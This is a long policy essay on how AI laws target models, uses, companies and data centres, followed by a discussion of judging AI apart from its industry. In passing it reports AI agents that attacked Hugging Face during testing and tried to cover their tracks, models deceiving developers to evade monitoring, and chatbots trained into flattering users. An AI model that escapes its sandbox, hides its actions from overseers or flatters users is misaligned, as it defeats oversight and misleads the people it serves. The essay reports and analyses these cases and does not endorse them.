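The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets extra duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. This threshold is a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations that President Biden's executive order used and California uses now, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. Developers of models above the threshold must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The Act relaxes some duties for developers who publish their models openly, but not for models above the threshold.

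In the made-up case, tests before release might show the developer that the model is good at breaking into computers. They wouldn't reveal the bias against women, which comes from hiring records the developer never sees. A developer who discovers the hacking ability a month after release can't take back the copies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that training computation is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and is becoming a worse one. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason through a problem before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at programming. Training o1-mini almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Reasoning models also do better when they have longer to think, so their abilities depend partly on computation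 done after training.

The operations are also hard to count. Companies use one model to write training text for another, and they abandon runs halfway or restart them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving out repeated and discarded work would let developers hide much of their effort from regulators. A company could also use a model above the threshold to discover a training method that needs fewer operations, then train the successor below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law routinely uses rough proxies, but they object that this one is becoming a less accurate measure of what it stands for.

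### Rules on uses

The AI Act also lists "high-risk" uses, which include selecting job applicants, marking exams, deciding who gets credit, and parts of policing and border control. A firm that makes hiring software would have to examine its training data for bias, keep records, and design the tool so that a person can overrule it. The employer would have to assign someone to supervise it. The same duties would apply if the firm had built the tool from a few simple decision trees, which is sensible, because the rejected applicants would suffer the same harm.

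The list does nothing about the criminal, whose break-in is already illegal. It also does little about harm caused during a company's own tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face, because the AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a product's release.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on uses can burden innovators more than rules on models, though people often recommend them as the easier option. An employer who faces a lot of paperwork may give up the tool, and the developer then loses a customer. Whether anyone else is worse off depends on how well the tool works.

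### Rules on companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or on computing. They compare this with banking and insurance, where American regulators supervise the firm because its products are risky and change quickly. By their estimate, only five to ten American firms develop the most advanced systems. A rule on companies can also cover conduct that no test of a model would reveal, such as how a firm protects its research secrets or watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. They do not propose this approach for narrow programs such as face recognition.

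California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets developers' duties by both the size of their models and their revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "large frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish its methods for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, follow them, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. A developer with an equally large model but less revenue has lighter duties.

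In the made-up case, SB 53 would require a company above the revenue threshold to assess the model for catastrophic risks before publishing it. The software firm would have no duties under the law, and its tool's bias wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The hospital break-in might not count either. The definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it would exclude an attack that a criminal directed himself. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the law does not make developers liable for what happens downstream.

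SB 53 handles the Hugging Face attack better. A developer must report an incident within 15 days if its model deceives the developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception are exempt, but OpenAI was testing for hacking, so an attack like this one plausibly requires a report.

The made-up case therefore needs at least two laws, one for the hiring tool and one for the model that anyone can download. The AI Act contains both kinds of rule, and other legislatures could adopt both too. According to a summary published by Trahan's House office, a federal discussion draft defines both a "frontier model" and a "large frontier developer", as SB 53 does.

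According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wants more regulation, by August 2026 the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of advanced models on criteria it had not specified. A company can't plan around such criteria as it can around a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because it can't calculate whether its model meets them.

### The fight over SB 1047

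What an AI law should target became a public dispute in 2024, when California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047. The bill at first applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Critics objected that computing gets cheaper, so the threshold would eventually cover small firms' models, and an amendment added a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million.

Together, the two thresholds imply a price of one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations. If that price halved every two years, the same training would cost $12.5 million after six years. A start-up could then exceed the compute threshold but still be exempt because its spending would fall below the cost threshold.

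Covered developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in certain kinds of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to such a harm. Developers would also have needed a way to shut a model down. This requirement alarmed people who publish models openly until an amendment limited it to copies under the developer's control.

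Supporters of the bill included Hinton, Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies. Musk said California should probably pass it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investors Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared it would harm universities and open-source developers. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress also opposed it. Representative Zoe Lofgren said it focused on hypothetical dangers rather than present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes.

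The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that the law should regulate applications rather than models. He compared a general-purpose model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a car or a guided bomb. The comparison suits a hiring tool well. It suits hacking less well, because a model that is good at hacking needs very little added to it, and a motor can't help its owner design the rest of the bomb. Governments also restrict some ingredients, such as explosives, without waiting to see what people make from them.

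Opponents who called the bill an effective altruist project had a point about its origins. One of its three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs and which has received grants from Open Philanthropy. Hendrycks had also co-founded a company that tests AI systems, and he gave up his stake after critics said he could profit from the bill. But the other two sponsors were a youth group and an organisation that campaigns on economic inequality, and the actors' union, which also supported the bill, had its own reasons to distrust AI companies.

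Voters also learned little about the clauses from the label. Someone who thought an AI disaster was impossible could fairly complain about the cost of writing plans and paying auditors, but had less reason to fear the lawsuits.

People on the other side based their argument on the company's conduct instead. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, both former OpenAI researchers, pointed out that Altman called for regulation in public while his company opposed an actual bill. The charge of inconsistency was fair, but readers still had to study the bill to judge whether it was any good.

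Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His message to legislators did not mention effective altruism. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

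The first of these objections supports covering more models, while the second supports exempting many uses of the models already covered. The second also suits the hiring tool better than the danger that worried Wiener, because someone designing a pathogen at home is not in any setting that a regulator would list in advance.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their conclusions in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues). Three months later he signed SB 53, also written by Wiener. It has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, adds the revenue test, and contains no test of use. The biggest change was the lighter burden. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes a retreat from direct mandates to reporting duties, and an analysis for the California State Assembly calls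 the new bill's approach "very light-touch". Newsom had criticised the threshold in 2024, but he evidently accepted it when it triggered lighter duties.

### Limiting the buildings

In 2026 many legislators instead targeted data centres. On 14 July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, halted new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts of power. The halt lasts up to a year and is meant to protect the environment and the electricity grid (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that bills to restrict new centres had been introduced in fourteen state legislatures, though towns and counties had imposed most of the limits in force. Luccioni and LaCroix list similar halts in San Francisco, in Hamilton, Ontario, and across Thailand. A data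 centre is the natural target for complaints about electricity or water because it uses them.

Senator Bernie Sanders has used the same tool for a different purpose. In March 2026 he proposed a national halt on AI data centers, which he said would slow the advance of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers as populists seize on AI fears* (2026). The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), begins with a list of warnings, including Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe us out and others about executives who expect to replace workers.

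There is a reasonable case for controlling a technique through the data centres it needs, because a site with its own power station is easier to see than a company training a model. But this works only if dangerous progress needs *new* data centres. A halt on construction would leave existing ones running, and a company could switch computers from answering customers' questions to training its next model.

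Small sites can also do a lot of computing. The AI chips that companies were buying in 2023 each drew roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including their share of cooling and other equipment, and performed roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A 20-megawatt building could run about 14,000 of them, which together would perform 10²⁵ operations in three weeks and 10²⁶ in about seven months. A building at New York's limit of 50 megawatts would need eight days for 10²⁵ operations and less than three months for 10²⁶. New York's halt is therefore almost no obstacle to training a powerful model, though Hochul did not present it as one.

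Sanders's bill is stricter. It covers sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI, and smaller sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres in countries without comparable laws. The ban would stop companies from moving to those countries with American chips, but it would not restrict countries that make their own chips.

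The conditions for ending the halt go well beyond safety. Congress would have to provide for government approval of AI products, share the companies' wealth, let communities reject a site, require union jobs, and prevent job losses, higher electricity bills and climate damage. A company could show that its models were safe and still be unable to build. The bill makes more sense as a bargaining position, because the halt would give companies that want to build a reason to accept the other laws. Someone can support it on those grounds without believing Hinton's estimate.

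### Banning superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September, targets the technique directly. It would forbid anyone to build or deploy a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell such systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

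The European Union uses the same threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but crossing it there brings testing and reporting duties, while crossing it under this bill would stop the work. The threshold is a rough proxy, and its errors do much more harm when the penalty is a halt. By outside estimates, OpenAI passed it with GPT-4 in 2023, so the pause would cover new models far short of superintelligence. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The pause would indeed not cover small predictive programs, such as those that read scans.

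The wording of the ban has already changed. An early summary from Sanders's Senate office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as matching *or* exceeding people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that the best models already do this. The bill also bans "precursor" abilities, including the ability to deceive humans. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to cover their tracks, so the bill, read literally, might ban models that companies already have.

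Ball and Ramakrishnan had raised a more basic problem with such triggers a year earlier. Dangerous abilities are likely to appear while a model is still in training, when they are hardest to measure, so a developer may not learn that a system is forbidden until after building it. The sponsors offer the pause as a remedy because a developer can count operations before training starts.

Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the ban as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people cannot control. The ban would apply to everyone, including universities and charities, so the case for it doesn't depend on who owns the companies. Several of the companies' employees support it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for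 humanity", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, which also fears superintelligence, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

The bill looks unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and a president who denounces a "globalist scheme to control" AI would have to sign it. If something like it did pass, inspecting data centres would be more useful than banning them. Inspectors who knew where the large groups of chips were could check whether anyone was training a model above the limit, while a hospital renting a few machines in the same building could keep using them.

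### Does a vague word make a law fail?

Luccioni and LaCroix would expect all these laws to disappoint, because they argue that policy on "AI" must fail if the word doesn't refer to a single class of technology. They cite competing definitions of AI, sometimes within one legal system, and Biden's executive order, which they consider outdated almost from the start because of its computing threshold.

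SB 53 defines an AI model very broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which might include a spam filter. But a company's duties under the law depend on whether its model is general-purpose, how much computing went into it, and how much the company earned. A judge could therefore decide a case under SB 53 without deciding what counts as AI.

The executive order is also a weak example for their claim. If 10²⁶ was the wrong number, the mistake was about how computing power relates to danger, and even a perfectly clear definition of AI wouldn't have fixed it. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, so there was little time to see how it worked.

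The claim is stronger against laws whose scope depends on the vague word. Sanders's moratorium bill would require the government to approve "artificial intelligence products" before release but doesn't define the term, so Congress would first have to decide whether it includes chess programs. A company could also exploit a loose definition by calling its hiring tool a statistical model.

Wood and colleagues object to the word "AI" in law as well, and want governments to regulate only particular systems and their applications. They quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who compares AI with electricity. But governments regulate electricity at several points, with separate rules for power stations, household wiring and toasters, so inspectors can deal with a dangerous toaster without closing a power station.

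## Can the technology be judged apart from the industry that makes it?

Sorting claims about AI by their target works only if people can judge a method of building software, or a product that uses it, without also judging the companies that pay for it. Some critics of the industry think they can't, because the companies and their beliefs are part of what AI is. In their view, anyone who sets these aside to look at "the technology" has already accepted the industry's description of it.

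### The doctor's assistant

*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an August 2026 essay on Bruce Schneier's site, defends judging the technology apart from the industry by sorting AI's problems into technological and economic ones. A system that mixes up facts or falls for a silly trick has a technological problem. Questions about who benefits from AI, who pays for its electricity, and whether companies take publishers' work and income are about incentives, and better engineering won't settle them.

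The essay's example is an AI assistant for a doctor. The assistant could give her more time to listen to her patients and explain things to them. Or her practice's managers could use it to give her five times as many patients and dismiss four of her colleagues. The same software would work for either plan, so testing it could not predict which one the managers will choose.

The essay discusses a remark by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who said on Ezra Klein's podcast in 2021 that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". The blog post *Ted Chiang* reproduces the passage. Chiang asked how much people would fear a new technology if the whole world were run like Denmark, with health care and child care for everyone and perhaps a basic income. He thought they would fear it much less. Some technologies would still be harmful, he said, but people could weigh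 a technology's merits without wondering how a corporation would use it against them.

Chiang's point is persuasive about jobs, since losing one is much less frightening in a country with generous support. But according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Klein had asked him about superintelligent AI that copies itself. Generous unemployment pay would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. Companies under less pressure to compete might have built a better sandbox, which would make capitalism one cause of the danger, but the danger itself would still be a system that its makers can't control. Chiang separately doubted that danger because, as he argued in the *New Yorker*, programs are unlikely to keep designing better versions of themselves. That is a claim about the technique, so its truth doesn't depend on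 a country's economic system.

He also thinks that confusing the two hurts critics of the economy. In a 2023 essay that Pixel Envy's *Artificial Intelligence McKinsey* quotes, he complained that anyone who criticises capitalism is now accused of opposing technology and progress. If the two were kept separate, a critic could say that she likes the doctor's assistant but objects to the managers.

The Schneier on Security essay dismisses pauses in AI research, halts on data centres and government screening of models, arguing that they overlook the social problems behind AI. It recommends making companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, taxing their profits and enforcing competition law. Those are reasonable remedies for the economic problems. But a person who wants a pause because engineers may lose control of a system is raising a technological problem, which a tax doesn't address.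 By the essay's own method, somebody would have to examine that danger before rejecting the pause.

### Apertus

The essay's best example of AI without private profit is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They trained it on a public supercomputer and published its training data and code. CSCS (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without a commercial provider, and that Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs it on local machines to search years of parliamentary transcripts for cases where politicians contradicted themselves.

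Apertus is a model for others to build on, and Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus* rejects the label "Switzerland's ChatGPT". When the organisation Current AI built a chatbot on Apertus, EPFL pointed out that it did not run the chatbot or manage its users' data, Petersen explains in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. Complaints about how the chatbot handles private conversations should therefore go to Current AI, and complaints about Apertus's training data to the Swiss researchers.

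Apertus, Switzerland's open AI model, serves as a rough experiment in which the technique stays much the same while the owner changes. Secrecy about the training data disappeared, which suggests that it came from the companies. Bias and the risk of misuse remained, so neither requires a profit motive. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports that Apertus reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems. *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that criminals can exploit the same abilities that make the model useful for defending against cyberattacks. However, this is only one model, and its makers, like the companies, trained it largely on text from the web, so the bias may come from the text and not from the method.

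The essay overstates how much of Apertus's training data was licensed. It says the developers used only data they had checked was licensed for AI, but heise online's *Apertus tested* reports that the data consists mainly of FineWeb, a huge collection of public web pages, along with sets of computer code and mathematics. The developers removed pages from sites whose settings now disallow automated copying, even where they had collected the pages earlier. That is more considerate than the usual practice, but website owners who don't disallow copying have not thereby granted a licence.

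Apertus is also weaker than the leading commercial models. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that after a year it had passed four million downloads and was closing the gap with its rivals, but weaknesses on key tasks still made it hard for the model to compete. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says it isn't meant to compete with the most advanced private models. It isn't wholly separate from the industry either. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), thanks the telecoms company Swisscom and Hugging Face's research team, and Public AI, a nonprofit that hosts the model, lists Intel and Amazon Web Services as partners. Apertus shows that public institutions can make a useful language model, but not that they can make one of the best.

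### AI as a trick, an ideology and a workforce

Bender would object to the idea of a technology that changes hands. She thinks "AI" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies, so her encyclopedia article describes what people do with the idea of AI. It describes AI as a research field, with its own conferences and journals, but also as a parlour trick. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to turn people's statements into questions. If someone typed "You hate me", it could ask what made them think so. Weizenbaum was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

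Bender explains the secretary's reaction by how people read. They work out what a sentence means by imagining what its author was trying to convey, and they do this by reflex even when there is no author. Because companies sell quite different programs under the same name, "AI", a buyer impressed by a chatbot is more willing to trust a program sold as able to spot criminals by their faces.

Bender argues that AI also hides labour. Amazon's "just walk out" shops let customers leave without stopping at a till, but workers in India handled the payments. Workers in Mexico have taken control of self-driving cars in the United States when necessary. One research firm she cites estimated that data work, such as labelling examples, makes up about 80% of the effort of making a product with machine learning. This labour matters for judging what the systems can do, as well as who profits from them,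 because anyone who judges the shop as software alone will credit the software with the workers' efforts.

That is a good reason to look at the workers, but it doesn't count against judging the software, the company and the workforce separately. Bender could expose the shop only by distinguishing what the software did from what the workers did. Someone who treated all three as one thing called AI would have had no reason to check which of them did the work.

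Bender bases the claim that AI is an ideology on the work of the researcher Ali Alkhatib, who defines AI as "an ideological project to shift authority and autonomy away from individuals" and towards centralised power. Alkhatib was responding to the three questions Narayanan and Kapoor use to decide what counts as AI, which he thinks are the wrong ones to ask. For a family whose benefits a computer has cut off, it matters less whether the program learned from examples or followed written rules than that nobody in the office will now take responsibility for the decision.

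Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, and Glen Weyl, an economist, made a related argument in WIRED's *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* (2020). They began with the common worry that China will win the AI race because it can gather data without Western privacy rules. In their view, the race makes sense only to people who already believe that machines designed by a small elite should become independent of human beings and eventually replace them. Lanier had earlier compared AI, in *The Myth Of AI*, to a god whose pyramid builders are really serving the priests. Translators whose work feeds translation programs are likewise told that they are helping "the AI", he argued, when they are enriching whoever owns the computers.

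Lanier and Weyl leave room to judge the technology on its own, although their title, "AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology," seems to rule that out. They contrast the ideology with the algorithms, which people could keep while giving up the belief. For example, a translation program would run on much the same code if its makers paid the translators whose work it uses.

### Connected, or the same thing?

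In *AI as Ideology*, Jeffrey Reid argues from Marx that the many meanings of "AI" are an illusion and that a single ideology lies behind them. He stresses that he means more than an ideology *about* AI. On his view, it doesn't matter whether a chatbot's answer is true, because its language is capital and ideology either way. But the truth of the answer matters a great deal to someone who asks a chatbot about the dose of a medicine.

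Evidence can count against the claim that industry shapes AI but not against the claim that AI *is* the industry's project, so the second isn't just a stronger version of the first. If the search for profit makes chatbots biased, then models built without that motive should be less biased, and Apertus is evidence that they aren't. Alkhatib's definition can't be tested this way. If a canton gained control over its documents by using Apertus, he could accept an exception to his definition or say that Apertus isn't AI. Saying that Apertus isn't AI is consistent, but it makes "AI concentrates power" true by definition, so the statement can't help anyone judge whether a particular program does.

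The Stanford Social Innovation Review more carefully calls AI an ideological project "as it’s currently developed and deployed", which implies that different development might have a different result. Readers can then ask which part of the development would have to change. Bender's own evidence fits this qualified claim better than the claim that AI and the ideological project are the same thing. She cites researchers who counted the image-processing papers used in patents. In the 1990s, about as many papers were used in surveillance patents as were used only in other patents. By the 2010s the first group had grown fivefold, while the second had hardly changed. The figures suggest that customers for surveillance influenced the research, though they could also mean that the research made surveillance easier to sell. Either way, the researchers could find the connection only by counting the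 papers and the patents separately.

### What training at large scale requires

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished technologies that people could have designed or arranged differently from technologies that bring a particular form of power with them. This distinction offers a way to ask how closely a technology is tied to a social order.

Langdon Winner's "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" distinguishes technologies that people use to settle a political dispute from technologies that are political by nature. His examples of the first kind include the pneumatic moulding machines that Cyrus McCormick II installed at his Chicago factory in the 1880s for about $500,000. They made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, and he abandoned them after three years, but by then he had used them to get rid of the skilled workers who had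 organised a union. The atom bomb belongs to the second kind, because any government that owns one, democratic or not, needs a strict chain of command to control it. Winner also separates technologies that *require* certain social arrangements from those that are only *strongly compatible* with them. Solar panels, for example, suit local control but don't require it.

Large language models are hard to judge as a technique alone because training them costs a great deal of money. The Apertus model used 6 million hours of chip time in its final training run and perhaps 10 million in all, according to Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now*. At the commercial rates the post assumes, $6 to $10 an hour, the total would cost $60 million to $100 million. The resulting model has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, which is about the size of commercial models from 2023.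 Leading companies now work with trillions of parameters.

Here the technique does shape the industry, because with present methods only a large institution can train a very large model. In Winner's terms, training at this scale requires concentrated resources but is only strongly compatible with private companies, since a Swiss public project has trained a smaller model. Using a trained model takes far fewer resources, as Bajour's newsroom shows. The claim that AI concentrates power is therefore better supported for training than for use.

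The industry shapes the technique too. Bender traces the race for scale back to the 1980s, when the language researcher Robert Mercer said that "there's no data like more data", and then to 2012, when a large neural network made good use of a huge set of labelled images. She grants that the idea of a thinking machine doesn't in itself require using resources on today's scale. The Schneier on Security essay agrees that nothing in the technology forces companies to constantly retrain models at the largest possible size or to run them on every web search, and it points to smaller, cheaper Chinese models. Both sides therefore accept that scale is partly a choice, but they disagree about whether "AI" should refer to the systems companies have chosen to build or to all those they could have built.

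Public funding doesn't guarantee that a technology will benefit everyone equally. Researchers at the University of California, a public university, developed a mechanical tomato harvester that reduced costs by $5 to $7 a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Langdon Winner found no sign that anybody had planned this. A free AI model that only big organisations had the staff to adapt could have a similar effect, whoever paid for it.

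Winner's discussion of nuclear power also bears on fears of an AI catastrophe. He worried that if plutonium became a common fuel, governments would use background checks, wiretaps and informers to prevent its theft. If an AI model could help anyone with a copy build a weapon, officials would have similar reasons to guard the copies and watch the people near them. The more dangerous someone thinks the technique is, the more they should expect it to have political effects of its own, whoever owns it.

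### Flattery

Chatbots often tell people what they want to hear. The Schneier on Security essay lists this flattery as a technological problem but explains it as a choice by developers, who train models to please users. By the essay's own sorting, it belongs with both the technological problems and those caused by developers' choices.

Chatbots flatter users partly because of how they are trained. Companies usually have people rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind the raters like. People like agreement, and researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, as did programs that imitate human raters. A charity that trained a chatbot this way would probably get some flattery too.

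The essay gives no data for its claim about motives, but an episode at OpenAI provides some. In April 2025 the company withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it praised users absurdly. OpenAI explained that the update had made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because its ratings and trials with users looked good. One would expect a firm that wants users to come back to pay attention to their approval. But OpenAI also withdrew the update when people complained, so the same commercial interest limited the flattery.

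The evidence supports a causal link from industry to product, through a training method that makes flattery easy. Researchers could estimate how much the profit motive adds by running the same test on Apertus, a public model, and commercial models of similar size, such as asking each a factual question and then insisting on a wrong answer. If Apertus accepted the wrong answer as often as the others, the ratings would be more to blame, and changing the owner would not fix the problem.

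### Monsanto and the modified seed

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops faced a similar question a generation earlier. From 1996 the American company Monsanto sold soybeans engineered to survive its weedkiller, Roundup. Farmers who bought them had to agree not to save seed for the next year. Many campaigners came to treat the company, the seeds and genetic engineering as one enemy.

Several complaints about genetically modified crops also apply to conventionally bred ones. Breeders have made crops that tolerate weedkillers without inserting any genes, and spraying those crops raises the same worries about chemicals. American farmers were already buying new maize seed every year after hybrids spread in the 1930s, because the offspring of hybrids yield less. Jack Kloppenburg's history of American plant breeding, *First the Seed* (1988), argues that this was a large part of why hybrids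 appealed to seed companies, and that breeders might have improved ordinary varieties just as well. So business interests shaped breeding methods long before genetic engineering. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to health than conventionally bred ones, and advised regulators to judge each new plant by its characteristics, whatever method had produced it.

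Campaigners also opposed GM crops that Monsanto had nothing to do with. In 2012 some threatened to destroy a trial of GM wheat at Rothamsted Research, a publicly funded institute in England, although the scientists had promised not to patent it. Others called Golden Rice, which public researchers engineered to supply vitamin A, a Trojan horse for the industry. They meant that accepting a charitable GM crop would lead people to accept commercial ones. That could be right, and it could be tested by looking at which GM crops countries approved afterwards, but it has no bearing on whether the rice is safe to eat.

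Members of the public made more distinctions than the campaigns did. Around 2000 Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues ran 55 focus groups in five European countries and found that objections to genetically modified crops seldom depended on mistakes about genetics. People asked why anyone needed the crops, who would profit, and whether officials who had mishandled mad cow disease would admit it if something went wrong. They were mostly judging institutions, and the institutions' past conduct was good evidence for those judgements.

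In the European Union's 2010 Eurobarometer survey, just over half of respondents supported giving apple trees a disease-resistance gene from wild apples, but only about a third supported using a gene from another species, such as a bacterium. Both methods involve genetic engineering, and the questions didn't mention a company. People who accepted the first method and refused the second can't have been objecting to Monsanto or to genetic engineering as such.
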